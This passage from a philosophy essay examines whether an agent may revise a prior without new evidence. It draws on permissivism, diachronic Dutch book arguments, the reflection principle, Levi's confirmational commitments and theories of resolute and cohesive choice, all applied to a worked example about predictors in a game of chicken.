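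Objective Bayesians can make the stronger claim that the new prior comes closer to satisfying a norm that binds everyone. If the norm requires a flat prior, Alice's revision from 1/20 to 1/4 looks like progress on the list of two, where the target is 1/2. But on the list of eleven the target is 1/11, so the revision moves her further away and makes her prior worse. Objective Bayesians therefore have to settle which list to use before they can say whether a prior has improved.

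The philosopher Hanti Lin proposes another standard in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, with the slogan "Think ahead, work backward." It places requirements on posteriors, the probabilities an agent has after receiving evidence. Since conditionalization connects priors with posteriors, these requirements rule out any prior that would lead to posteriors that violate them.

One of Lin's examples is Abner Shimony's 1970 norm that every serious hypothesis must be able to become probable. If the question is whether all ravens are black, some possible evidence must raise "yes" above 1/2, and other possible evidence must do the same for "no". This norm differs from a ban on priors of zero. If probabilities are ordinary numbers, the ban excludes spreading probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin, as statisticians often do, because each exact bias then gets a probability of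 zero. If probabilities can be infinitely small, the ban is too weak, because an agent could give "all ravens are black" an infinitely small prior that no finite number of black ravens would lift above 1/2.

Lin's more ambitious example concerns simplicity. A statistician wants to find the curve that produced some scattered data points, without assuming that it has a particular form, such as a straight line. She can approximate a curve by a series of flat steps, with each more complex model doubling the number of steps. The requirement on her posteriors is that, with enough data, they would very probably concentrate around the true curve, whichever it was. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1998 that this requirement, together with some standard technical assumptions, forces the prior probabilities of the more complex models to fall extremely fast. After k doublings they must be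 shrinking faster than 1/k!, apart from a constant factor. This justifies favoring simpler models without appealing to taste. Lin points out that subjectivists permit priors that fall as slowly as one likes, and argues that objectivists who want flatness would require a slow fall.

Critics object that nobody lives to see the long run. Lin answers that the long run is a thought experiment, like the brain in a vat. Conditionalization ties what someone believes after seeing evidence to what she believed before. So if she ought to be confident that all ravens are black after seeing an enormous sample of black ravens, that constrains what she may believe now, with a small sample or none.

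Requirements on posteriors give "better" a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's preferred list, but they don't determine which of Alice's two priors is better. If she always dares, one observation reveals the predictor's type whichever prior she started from. The requirements would rule out a prior of zero for crazy predictors, but they don't determine how far above zero she should start.

Lin also discusses an objection that could block Alice from using any such standard. If her prior violates a norm, such as one requiring flatness, she can obey the norm only by changing her probabilities without new evidence. Conditionalization forbids this, so the objector concludes that there can't be such a norm. Lin replies that the same reasoning would rule out nearly every norm except coherence and conditionalization, including ones that subjectivists accept. It also assumes that conditionalization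 takes priority when norms conflict. Lin prefers to read both norms as descriptions of an ideal. An agent who has already fallen short of it needs further guidance, much as "there ought to be no war" doesn't settle how to respond to an invasion. So Alice's prior isn't right just because she already holds it, though she may still be open to criticism for how she abandons it.

### Whether there is anything to discover

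Macé and colleagues doubt that reasonable undiscovered principles for priors exist, even for claims of logic and mathematics, where they think such principles might matter most. The difficulties with indifference, maximum entropy and simplicity make this doubt hard to dismiss. Problems like these are old, and each proposed repair seems to need a further choice about which possibilities to list, which constraints to impose or which language to use.

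Still, Alice can find that one principle is worse than another without finding the best one or having a complete theory of priors. She can notice that her sense of strangeness depends on the stories she has heard, and that stories overrepresent some kinds of opponent and leave out others. Her case for 1/4 is correspondingly modest, because it depends on disputable claims about hunches and about the processes that produce predictors. The doubt is more serious for logical priors, because no process produces mathematical truths at a frequency she could estimate.

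### If several priors are permissible

If no principle is uniquely right, then perhaps several priors are rational on the same evidence, as Pettigrew assumes. Permissivism is the general view that two people with the same evidence can disagree without either being irrational. Its opponents defend uniqueness, the view that each body of evidence supports exactly one response. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that uniqueness implies implausibly exact facts, such as a specific number of observed black ravens, perhaps 28, at which it first becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black.

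Roger White attacked permissivism in his 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness". Ye (2019) restates his argument with a juror who, after careful thought, believes that Jack is guilty. She then learns that the same evidence would also have made it rational to believe him innocent, and it is unclear what reason she has to keep her belief instead of switching. White adds that she might as well have taken a pill at random from a pair, one producing belief in guilt and the other belief in innocence. If either belief would be rational, it is hard to see what she gained by studying the evidence.

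Schoenfield answers that people weigh evidence by their own standards, which for a Bayesian are her priors. Part of having a standard is trusting it to lead to the truth. If a pill changed the juror's belief but not her standards, she might end up with a belief that is probably false by those standards. If it changed her standards too, she would be content afterwards, but beforehand she expects the new standards to be less reliable guides to the truth. Either way, she has a reason to refuse the pill. She can't defend her standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield argues that the same is true of people who believe in uniqueness. Balin (2022) defends uniqueness in *A Defense of Impermissivism* but grants that this standards-based version of permissivism doesn't appear to face the objection from arbitrariness.

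Schoenfield's answer explains why an agent shouldn't switch priors on a whim, because her present prior looks best when she judges by it. But this doesn't give Alice a reason to keep hers, since she no longer trusts the feeling behind 1/20. Even if her prior is her standard, she can criticise one part of it using her opinions about things other than predictors, including how often her hunches have been right.

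Where a prior came from matters too. In *Dynamic Permissivism*, Podgorski imagines a scientist who picks two sets of background standards that lead to opposite opinions on some question, then tosses a coin to decide which to instil in a child. When the child grows up and learns this, it seems she should lose confidence in her opinion, even though it looks good by the standards she was given.

Schoenfield resists the general lesson by comparing someone whose religious upbringing gave him his belief in God with someone who may have taken a drug that makes people reason badly about logic. The second person should worry, because the possibility that he took the drug is a reason to think his conclusion is irrational. But the religious upbringing may have instilled rational standards, and she argues that if it did, the believer can keep his belief. If the mere chance that a belief is false were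 enough to undermine it, people would have to give up their beliefs in every permissive case, and no permissive cases would be left.

Alice's complaint about 1/20 is closer to the drug case. She objects that feelings of strangeness are unreliable, which is stronger than saying she might have felt differently had she grown up elsewhere. If she had only the weaker objection, she could keep 1/20 by Schoenfield's argument, though Podgorski's coin would still leave some doubt about whether she should.

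Callahan (2019) argues in *Epistemic Existentialism* that what it is rational for an agent to believe depends partly on her choices and active commitments, so it can change as she makes different epistemic commitments. Alice could then rationally hold a prior of 1/20 before committing to a new principle and 1/4 afterwards. But this would show only that she may now use the new prior. If choosing a principle is enough to justify using it, Alice could choose the old one again tomorrow, and she would need some other reason to call either choice an improvement.

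### Four complaints about a prior

Suppose Alice believed that 1/20 and 1/4 were both permissible and chose 1/20 by tossing a coin. She has no reason to toss again, because her current policy is better by her present prior and a second toss would be no more sensitive to the truth than the first. If Podgorski's example makes her uneasy, she could average the two numbers to get 3/20, and she should then give way. But she would be adopting a principle of averaging, which is a step towards assigning probabilities to principles themselves. Unless she can defend that principle, she should keep 1/20.

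She has a much stronger complaint if her principle is incoherent. Suppose she accepted the rule "treat the items on any list of possibilities as equally probable". Applied to her lists of two and three, it gives crazy predictors a probability of both 1/2 and 2/3, which no coherent prior can do. Subjectivists and objectivists can agree that she must give up the rule. She may not have to give up the number, since 1/2 for each type is coherent by itself, or the policy, since she should give way under either figure. If she had used the list of eleven and committed herself to daring, the same rule applied to the list of two would have supported giving way. The rule would then not support her commitment, and she would need a new principle before she could say which policy her prior favours.

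In the original case, Alice's principle is coherent but she no longer endorses it. Whether she should revise the prior depends on her objection. If she says only "I don't use hunches any more", she gives no reason for the change. But she identifies a fault if she says "My hunches follow the stories I've heard, and the stories aren't a fair sample", and it would be a fault whichever policy the hunch had favoured. Given that objection, a subjectivist can accept the revision because it fits better with the rest of her opinions. An objectivist will also want to know whether 1/4 is closer to the prior she ought to have had. Alice may be unable to prove that it is, but she has better grounds for 1/4 than she had for 1/20.

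Finally, Alice might find nothing wrong with how she arrived at 1/20 but dislike the result, which commits her to crashing in one game out of twenty. The prospect of crashing may give her a reason to re-examine her prior, but it gives her no reason to think crazy predictors are more common. Podgorski gives a parallel example about beliefs rather than probabilities, in which someone casually believes that Joe was at a party and then finds that a murder trial depends on it. The stakes oblige him to reconsider, but only the evidence can settle what he should conclude. Someone who wants a different answer also has a motive to find faults in the principle that gave the old one, so Alice should ask whether she would have made the same criticism if accepting it had still left her committed to the policy she disliked.

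## Does revising a prior make an agent incoherent over time?

Alice objects to her hunch for a reason that would apply whichever policy the hunch had favoured. But moving her probability from 1/20 to 1/4 without new evidence breaks conditionalization. According to David Lewis's Dutch strategy argument, anyone who breaks that rule can lose money however things turn out. Whether the argument applies to Alice depends on what she and a bookmaker know beforehand.

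### How the farmer loses 25 cents

Lewis's argument, which Paul Teller first reported in 1973, treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.4 regards $0.40 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and will buy or sell at that price.

The farmer in the earlier example thought rain 80% probable given a forecast of rain, but only 30% probable once he heard that forecast. Suppose that on Monday he already plans to respond this way, and he thinks Tuesday's forecast is 50% likely to predict rain. He will hear the forecast whatever it is. A bookmaker who knows all this can sell him three tickets on Monday, following a recipe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*.

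| What the ticket pays | Why the farmer thinks the price fair | Price |
|---|---|---|
| $1 if the forecast is for rain and it rains | 1/2 × 0.8 × $1 | $0.40 |
| $0.80 if the forecast is not for rain | 1/2 × $0.80 | $0.40 |
| $0.50 if the forecast is for rain | 1/2 × $0.50 | $0.25 |

The farmer has now spent $1.05. If the forecast is not for rain, he collects $0.80 and has lost $0.25. If it is for rain, he collects $0.50 and still holds the ticket that pays $1 if it rains. He now thinks rain is 30% probable, so he accepts the bookmaker's offer to buy the ticket back for $0.30. He has again recovered $0.80 and lost $0.25, whether or not it rains.

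The two 40-cent tickets together amount to buying a ticket on rain for $0.80, with a refund if the forecast is not for rain. The bookmaker makes his profit by buying the ticket back for $0.30. That profit would arise only after a forecast of rain, so he uses the 25-cent ticket to spread it over both cases. If A is the event they bet on, E is the evidence, and P₁ and P₂ are the farmer's probabilities before and after learning E, the sure loss is

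[P₁(A given E) − P₂(A)] × P₁(E).

The farmer's loss is (0.8 − 0.3) × 1/2, or $0.25. If he had planned to conditionalize, his price on Tuesday would have been $0.80 and he would have lost nothing. If he had planned to end up above 0.8, the bookmaker would have made the opposite trades. Brian Skyrms showed in 1987 that this kind of strategy doesn't work against an agent who conditionalizes.

### How Alice loses 20 cents

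A bookmaker needs only two transactions to guarantee a loss for an agent who plans to revise her principles. Suppose Alice decides today that tomorrow she will raise her probability that the predictor is crazy from 1/20 to 1/4, with no evidence in between, and a bookmaker knows this. Today she sells him a ticket for $0.05 that pays $1 if the predictor is crazy. Tomorrow she buys an identical ticket from him for $0.25. If the predictor is crazy, the two $1 payouts cancel, and if the predictor is normal, neither ticket pays, so she loses $0.20 either way.

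Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, describes a loss of the same form. Someone builds an exact duplicate of her body and surroundings. On Monday she pays $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if she once went to school. By Saturday the duplicate exists and has the same apparent memories, so she is unsure which of the two she is. She sells the ticket back for $0.60, losing $0.30, although she could have foreseen on Monday how her opinion would change.

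Schwarz argues that an ideally rational person who cared only about her net worth wouldn't knowingly and avoidably make deals that were certain to reduce it. The builder's goals are coherent, and each deal was the best one by her beliefs at the time, so he concludes that the fault lies in her beliefs. The same reasoning applies to Alice if she has planned her revision, because she can work out today that the two deals will cost her $0.20.

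She could avoid the loss by refusing to sell today. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher defended agents like her by arguing that they would foresee the loss, though Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, finds Skyrms's reply to them compelling. Even if she refuses, the mismatch remains. She would be turning down a price she considers fair because of an opinion she expects to hold tomorrow.

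### What the bookmaker has to know

Now suppose that neither Alice nor the bookmaker knows whether she will revise her prior, or in which direction. The bookmaker can buy a ticket from her today and sell her an identical one tomorrow, or do the reverse. The table shows her result if both trades happen.

| Bookmaker's plan | Alice moves to 1/4 | Alice stays at 1/20 | Alice moves to 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
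| Buy from her today, sell to her tomorrow | she loses $0.20 | no change | she gains $0.04 |
| Sell to her today, buy from her tomorrow | she gains $0.20 | no change | she loses $0.04 |

Neither plan guarantees him a profit. He can skip the second trade when it would go against him, but then today's ticket is an ordinary bet that he may lose. To be sure of a profit, he must know that the revision is coming and whether it will raise or lower her probability.

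He might still happen to buy from her today and sell to her tomorrow, and she would lose $0.20 on the two deals. But this can happen to someone who has done nothing wrong. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, imagines a person who thinks a claim is 60% probable and buys a $1 ticket on it for $0.60. Later evidence lowers the probability to 40%, so he pays another $0.60 for a $1 ticket against the claim. He has spent $1.20 on two tickets that will pay $1 in total, but he was right to follow the evidence. A bookmaker who knew no more than he did couldn't have planned this loss, since the evidence might have raised his probability instead.

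Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that a bookmaker has no strategy that guarantees a profit unless the agent has committed herself beforehand to departing from conditionalization in a particular way. So if Alice follows no fixed rule for changing her beliefs, the bookmaker can't exploit her this way. But as Gallow notes, the same is true of someone who chooses her new probabilities at random. Escaping the argument therefore doesn't show that an unforeseen revision is wise, and Alice still needs her criticism of the hunch to justify the new figure.

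A bookmaker can sometimes exploit an agent who has no firm plan to revise. Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to move to 1/4 tomorrow or stay at 1/20. She expects any change to be a passing mood, so her current probability for a crazy predictor, conditional on her moving to 1/4, is still only 1/20. The bookmaker buys the $1 ticket from her for $0.05, and the sale is cancelled if she doesn't revise. He also sells her, for $0.10, a ticket that pays $0.20 if she revises.

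If Alice doesn't revise, the sale lapses and she has lost the $0.10. If she does, she buys back the bet on the predictor for $0.25 and loses $0.20 on it, collects $0.20 from the other ticket, and is again $0.10 worse off. She is exposed to this loss because she gives a definite probability to a revision she doesn't trust. Even if she didn't, someone who knew more than she did about her future opinions could profit, and a predictor that knew her policy could profit without any bets.

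### Trusting a future opinion

The reflection principle, which van Fraassen defended in 1984, concerns this kind of trust. If P₀ is the agent's present probability function and P₁ is the one she will have later, it requires that

P₀(E given that P₁(E) = x) = x.

Here E stands for any event, such as the predictor being crazy. Suppose Alice will think tomorrow that there is a 25% chance the predictor is crazy. Conditional on that supposition, her probability now should also be 25%. If she satisfies the principle for every probability she might assign tomorrow, her current probability equals the average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to assign each one.

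An agent can satisfy this while expecting to revise. Suppose Alice knows that she will think harder about how to set priors, but doesn't know where it will lead. She gives a probability of 1/6 to ending up at 1/4 and 5/6 to ending up at 1/100. Her expected future probability is

1/6 × 1/4 + 5/6 × 1/100 = 1/20,

so the expected size of the revision is zero. If she would also trust either result, she satisfies the principle in full. She would then charge $0.25 today for a ticket sale that lapses unless she moves to 1/4, and the bookmaker would gain nothing by selling the ticket back to her at that price. But a zero expected change isn't enough without the trust. If she thought both results worthless and would stay at 1/20 on either supposition, the average would still come out right, but he could use the side bet to take about three cents from her.

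A bookmaker who can bet only on the predictor, and not on Alice's future opinions, has fewer opportunities. *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification* reports a theorem of Pettigrew's for this case. If none of the changes an agent might undergo would rule out any possibility, she is open to a sure loss exactly when she breaks his Weak Reflection Principle. With a single event to bet on, she breaks it when her present probability lies outside the range of her possible later ones. Alice's 1/20 lies between 1/100 and 1/4, so she is safe. If her possible later probabilities were 1/10 and 1/4, the bookmaker could buy a bet from her today and be sure of making at least five cents.

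Alice can have this kind of trust without thinking she is infallible. Briggs discusses Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock's character "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim. Joe corrects each mistake when he finds it and expects his overestimates and underestimates to balance, so he satisfies the reflection principle. An agent who expects to find faults in her principles can also satisfy it, provided she doesn't know which way the corrections will go.

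If Alice knows in advance what her new probability will be, she may have to adopt it immediately. Suppose she is certain that better reflection will take her to 1/4 tomorrow, and she trusts the result. Her probability conditional on holding 1/4 tomorrow is then 1/4. Since she is certain that she will hold 1/4, her unconditional probability must also be 1/4 today. Staying at 1/20 today would be incoherent, even if she did nothing tomorrow. So an agent who foresees the probability that a better principle will give her should adopt it at once, and the bookmaker then has no difference in prices to exploit. If she foresees only that she will find some better principle, she doesn't yet have a particular probability to adopt.

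But people can foresee changes for the worse. David Christensen's example is a drug that makes people believe they can fly. If you are sure you will take it, you can expect to believe soon that you can fly, but that is no reason to believe it now. Briggs adds a case closer to Alice's, about a change of standards. An agnostic is considering a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe, and she expects that studying there would probably make her a theist. She should take her expected conversion seriously if she thinks the university would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she has been missing, but it shouldn't affect her present opinion if she thinks the place would corrupt her judgment.

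Between these extremes, Briggs subtracts a correction from the future figure:

P₀(A given that P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to overstate what she would conclude by responding properly to accurate evidence. Suppose Alice is certain that she will move to 1/4. If she trusts the move completely, D is zero and she should hold 1/4 now. If she thinks it is worthless, D is 0.20 and she should stay at 1/20. If she thinks it is equally likely to be sound or worthless, D is 0.10 and she should hold 0.15. That is above the threshold of 1/10, so giving way would be the better policy today even if she only half trusts the revision.

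The equation follows from the probability calculus, so it doesn't determine how far Alice should trust her future principle. Briggs requires an agent to trust her future opinion completely only when she is certain that she will conditionalize and that her evidence will be accurate. Principle revision fails that condition by definition. Briggs also admits that the account can't cover an education that gives students good reason to doubt conditionalization. Coherence therefore doesn't require Alice to defer to whatever principle she will hold later. She has to assess the principle, as she did when she decided that stories were a poor sample of opponents.

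### Changing the rule and breaking the rule

Levi thought that agents could change such principles for good reason. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), he divides an agent's state of opinion into two parts. Her full beliefs are what she treats as settled. Her confirmational commitment is a rule that specifies which probabilities to hold for each set of full beliefs she might have. The two parts together determine her present probabilities, so she can change these probabilities by changing either part.

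Alice has changed the rule and left her full beliefs alone. Suppose a witness may report something about the predictor, and Alice thinks the report is three times as probable if the predictor is crazy as if it is not. Under her old rule, the probability that the predictor is crazy is 1/20 without the report and 3/22 with it. Under her new rule, it is 1/4 without the report and 1/2 with it. Under each rule, conditionalizing on the report takes her from the first probability to the second. Lewis's argument counts against a plan that mixes the rules, such as holding 1/20 now while intending to jump to 1/2 if the report arrives. A ban on replacing the old rule with the new one is a further demand, and an agent can reject it while still insisting that every rule she uses should conditionalize.

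Levi wrote that rational people shouldn't alter their confirmational commitments "without good reason", and Peter Gärdenfors took him to mean that such changes were exceptional. Levi answered that people shouldn't change their full beliefs without good reason either, yet nobody thinks those changes exceptional. He held that confirmational commitments should often undergo critical review. He separated them from full beliefs partly to let an agent's probabilities change while everything she treats as settled stays the same. His later *Probability logic, logical probability, and inductive support* keeps this view, requiring an agent's probabilities to follow her confirmational commitment except when she has good reason to modify it.

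Full beliefs and confirmational commitments call for different kinds of reasons. A full belief is true or false, so an agent deciding whether to adopt one can consider the risk of error. Levi thought that confirmational commitments were neither true nor false, and that it made no sense to ask about the risk of error in adopting one. Error mattered only indirectly, because a commitment might lead the agent to adopt false full beliefs. On this view, Alice can't justify her revision by claiming that 1/20 was false, but she can object that the method behind it was poor. Levi's distinction therefore allows her revision, but whether the revision is justified depends on her objection to the hunch.

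Schwarz's view may also allow Alice to revise her prior. He defends the conservative principle that, roughly, people shouldn't revise a belief in response to information that they had rationally regarded as irrelevant to it. Taken strictly, this would keep Alice at 1/20, since she has received no information. But he allows that there may be exceptions for agents who have reason to doubt their own rationality, who change their epistemic perspective, or who can improve their beliefs without drawing on relevant evidence. He doesn't need to settle these exceptions because none of them applies to the builder of the duplicate, but each arguably applies to Alice.

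### How much the argument proves

Christensen rejects Dutch strategies as a source of norms. He argues that beliefs held at different times needn't be consistent with each other any more than the beliefs of two people. If Ann sells a ticket for $0.05 and Bob buys an identical one for $0.25, they have lost $0.20 between them, but neither has been irrational. Brian Hedden goes further and rejects all norms that apply across time. Briggs replies that people need some coherence between their earlier and later selves to reason and make plans, so those selves should cohere more than two different people do.

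But Briggs doesn't want every Dutch strategy to count as a sign of incoherence, since the one for the reflection principle would condemn someone who sensibly distrusts the flying drug. Briggs therefore proposes a suppositional test to separate incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs can't all be true. Someone who believes that she holds two such beliefs is only doubting herself, because she may be right. For bets, the test is how the same bets would pay in every possible situation, including those in which the agent would never have accepted them. Bets that lose in every situation reveal incoherence, while bets that lose only in situations where the agent's beliefs would lead her to accept them reveal self-doubt.

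When Alice has planned her revision, her two deals lose $0.20 whether the predictor is crazy or normal, and her beliefs don't affect how the tickets pay. By the test, she is incoherent. The result is different when she gives her revision a probability of 1/2 and distrusts it. Suppose she doesn't revise, so she holds only the conditional sale and the ten-cent ticket. Those two bets would have left her $0.15 better off if she had revised and the predictor had been normal. Since they would make money in some situations, they reveal only self-doubt, which Briggs considers appropriate for anyone with reason to expect to become incoherent.

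The case is less clear if Alice revises without having planned or expected to. Briggs takes Lewis's argument to support a requirement that agents actually follow conditionalization. On that reading, Alice is incoherent simply because she moved to 1/4 without evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too strong, because consistency doesn't seem to require an agent to have a plan for changing her beliefs, or to carry out a plan she has. Gallow's example of the two 60-cent tickets supports this objection by showing that a person can make two deals that together lose money in every case without being at fault.

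Anna Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* (2012) that the Dutch book test sets the standard for coherence too high and counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. She sees no justification, without a satisfactory test, for accepting Lewis's argument while dismissing the parallel one for the reflection principle, so she rejects both. In 2015 she proposed a different test, by which bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. This test leaves open whether violating conditionalization is incoherent. Joel Pust has objected that, on a better account of logical form, it would still count self-doubt as incoherent. If Mahtani's 2012 argument succeeds, Lewis's argument doesn't show that Alice was incoherent, even if she planned her revision, though some other argument might still show that she was irrational.

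Gallow raises a problem that doesn't depend on any test. Lewis's argument assumes that the agent will learn exactly one item from a known list and that no two items on the list could both be true. The farmer's case meets this condition, because a forecast can't be both for rain and not for rain. If the possible items overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even an agent who conditionalizes.

For example, suppose someone will learn either that a fair die landed on four or lower, or that it landed on three or higher. Before learning anything, she thinks it 1/3 probable that the number is three or four. Either piece of evidence leaves four possible numbers, including three and four, so conditionalizing raises her probability to 1/2 whichever she learns. A bookmaker can buy a ticket from her that pays $1 if the number is three or four, for about $0.33 beforehand, and sell it back to her for $0.50 afterwards.

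A defender of conditionalization can reply that the agent should also take into account that she learned this item and not the other. If an informant chose at random between the two whenever both were true, her probability should stay at 1/3. But she can do this only if her hypotheses cover what she might learn as well as how the die might land. Gallow concludes that two popular ideas conflict: that it is irrational to be open to a sure loss, and that a rational response to evidence depends only on the agent's prior and the evidence she actually received. Defenders can restrict conditionalization to cases where the possible items don't overlap, but then the argument no longer supports following it in every case.

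The restriction matters for Alice because her hypotheses are about predictors, not the principles she might come to accept. If she has no opinion about which principles she might adopt, her case lacks the known list of possible changes that Lewis's argument needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar limit in discussing Richard Jeffrey's extension of conditionalization to experiences that make nothing certain. The Dutch strategy shows that something is wrong with adopting a rule in advance for abandoning old conditional probabilities, but not that an agent may never abandon them. It therefore counts against Alice if she stays at 1/20 while planning to move to 1/4, but has little force if she changes her mind when she discovers a fault.

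### Inconsistent plans and incoherent probabilities

Even if a bookmaker can't exploit Alice, her probabilities at the two times don't fit together as conditionalization requires, and she no longer prefers the plan she made. Critics might call the first incoherence and the second inconsistency, but either can happen without the other.

| What happens to Alice | Change in p | Does it follow conditionalization? | Does she still prefer her plan? |
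|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the predictor dare and chooses by her updated probabilities | 1/20 to 1 | yes | no, she prefers to swerve |
| She makes a small correction on reflection | 1/20 to 2/25 | no | yes, always daring is worth −0.8 and giving way −1 |
| She adopts her new principle | 1/20 to 1/4 | no | no, always daring is worth −2.5 and giving way −1 |

In the first row her probabilities fit together, and being updateless would have prevented the inconsistency. In the second row she breaks conditionalization, and a bookmaker could have taken three cents from her if she had planned the correction. But 2/25 is still below 1/10, so her commitment is unaffected. When she moves to 1/4, she can be accused of both inconsistency and breaking conditionalization. Being updateless doesn't protect her from inconsistency here, because the prior she uses to choose her policy has changed.

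The two charges also involve different kinds of loss. If Alice planned her revision and traded with the bookmaker, she would lose $0.20 whatever the predictor was like, so she would count it as a loss under both her old prior and her new one. Whether she loses by giving way instead of always daring depends on the predictor. She does worse by 1 against a normal predictor, which would otherwise have swerved, and better by 9 against a crazy one, with which she would have crashed. On average, the change of plan loses her 0.5 under the old prior and gains her 1.5 under the new one. A critic who says that she does worse by changing her plan therefore has to judge by the prior she has given up.

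## Does an earlier commitment still give a reason once its prior is rejected?

A critic could leave open which prior to judge by and argue that Alice may have a reason to dare simply because she settled on always daring, whatever she now thinks of 1/20. Whether she does depends on where a commitment gets its authority, meaning its power to give an agent a reason she wouldn't otherwise have. It might come from the commitment itself, from the prior she held when she made it, or from the prior she should have held. Some philosophers think that earlier commitments have no authority.

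### Sticking to a plan because it is the plan

Edward McClennen's 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* contrasts two ways of handling a plan that an agent will later be tempted to drop. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at each later point, discards every plan she wouldn't carry out, and chooses the best of the rest. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out, even at points where she would do something else if she had no plan.

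Before her revision, Alice did better by being resolute. A sophisticated Alice with a prior of 1/20 would foresee that she would swerve if she saw the predictor dare, so she would reject the policy of always daring and get −1. A resolute Alice could keep to that policy, which was worth −0.5.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a more extreme example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. Eating all of them is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes every one and ends up with −9. If she had planned to stop after a hundred pieces and kept to the plan, she would have had almost 1. When Satan offers the hundred and first piece, a resolute Eve would like to eat it,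 but she still thinks her plan was a good one.

Similarly, if Alice keeps her prior of 1/20 and sees a predictor dare, she would rather swerve, but she can still think that always daring was the best policy for someone who didn't know which type she would meet. Once she has moved to 1/4, she believes it was the worse policy from the beginning. McClennen's case for resolute choice is that people who carry out their plans do better than people who can't, but by her present prior this plan does worse.

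Resoluteness may be a good general habit even if it sometimes commits people to a bad plan, but Alice doesn't have to choose between keeping every plan and keeping none. She could keep her plans despite temptation or new evidence, and reopen them when she finds a fault in the prior behind them. With that habit, she would still have got −0.5 instead of −1 if 1/20 had survived her criticism. The habit may have other disadvantages if opponents can influence what she criticises.

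In his work on intention, Michael Bratman gives a different reason for sticking to plans. People have limited time to deliberate, and they arrange other things around what they intend to do. Someone who reopened every decision would waste effort and upset those arrangements, so it is reasonable to make a habit of leaving intentions alone unless they show signs of serious trouble. By this standard Alice should ignore a passing doubt about her plan. But she has found a fault in her only ground for it, she has time to think before she meets a predictor, and she stands to gain 1.5.

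Bratman also denied that people can create a reason for an act just by intending it. If they could, someone with no good reason to act could acquire one by deciding to do so. In later work he suggested asking whether a person would regret, at the end, having stuck to her plan. Someone who refuses a second drink is usually glad the next morning, but Alice would have little reason to be glad she stuck to her plan after a crash she could have avoided by swerving. Even when the prior is sound, then, his account offers little support for always daring.

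Richard Holton's work on willpower concerns resolutions, which are intentions people form to withstand desires they expect to have later. He distinguishes whether to reconsider a resolution from what one would conclude by doing so. A smoker who has resolved to quit will probably decide that one cigarette won't hurt if she reconsiders during a craving, so it is reasonable for her not to reconsider then.

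Suppose a man resolves to take no painkillers after an operation because he assumes that any remedy his grandmother disliked is dangerous. If he wants a pill at three in the morning, that is the desire he resolved to resist. But if he feels well the next afternoon and realises that his grandmother's dislikes are a poor guide to danger, he has a reason to reconsider that is independent of that desire. Alice's case is like the afternoon one, because she criticised her hunch when no predictor was in sight. If the same criticism had first occurred to her as a predictor drove towards her, Holton's account would give her reason to distrust it.

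### The prior Alice started with

Meacham's cohesive decision theory requires an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It doesn't rely on plans or willpower. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that Eve's disaster isn't a fault in standard decision theory, because it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying she would be fine in some other situation, and that other rules, such as his, would help her in the one she is in.

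A comprehensive strategy specifies an act for every decision problem an agent might face. Meacham evaluates each strategy by its cohesive expected utility, which in one version is

Σ P₀(w given S) × U₀(w).

Here S is the strategy, w ranges over the ways the world might be, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. She should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation.

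Cohesive decision theory differs from both resolute and sophisticated choice. If Alice had never made a plan, she would have no plan to stick to, but with an initial prior of 1/20 she should still dare when she sees the predictor dare. Meacham also considers an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to drink if she goes. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home, but cohesive decision theory requires her to go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Meacham counts this as one of the theory's counterintuitive results.

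If P₀ is the prior Alice actually started with, she should still dare after her revision. Meacham's strategies can depend on the agent's current probabilities, so she could consider daring while her probability is 1/20 and giving way once it is 1/4. But by her initial prior, giving way would lose her half a unit each time, unless that prior already treated a move to 1/4 as a sign that crazy predictors were common.

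Meacham considers the objection that agents should do what seems reasonable by their current probabilities, not their initial ones. He replies that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, because that is the theory in dispute. If the critic is asking why anyone should accept cohesive decision theory, Meacham answers that it deserves acceptance to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct.

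This reply works against someone who wants Alice to use her evidence, but Alice's complaint is different. She accepts that she should choose from the standpoint before the predictor moved, but objects to using a figure she got from stories. It is hard to find anything intuitively correct about crashing because of that figure. Meacham is uncomfortable reading P₀ as an agent's first set of probabilities, since using the first set rather than, say, the last seems arbitrary.

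A second version of his rule makes the arbitrariness easier to see. It uses current utilities and averages over what the agent now thinks her initial probabilities might have been. Suppose Alice has forgotten whether her initial probability was 1/20 or 1/4 and thinks each equally likely. The policy of always daring is then worth −10 × 0.15 = −1.5, so she should give way. If she finds a diary in which she wrote 1/20, she should go back to daring, although the diary contains no information about predictors.

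### The prior Alice should have had

In a footnote, Meacham suggests a more attractive reading, on which P₀ is the agent's ur-prior, the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. He credits Dennis Whitcomb with a related suggestion, which is to use the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. A participant in the 2023 discussion of open-minded updatelessness applied the idea to awareness growth, where the ur-prior can be the one the agent would or should have had if she had been more aware. For Alice, it would be the prior she should have had if her principles had been better.

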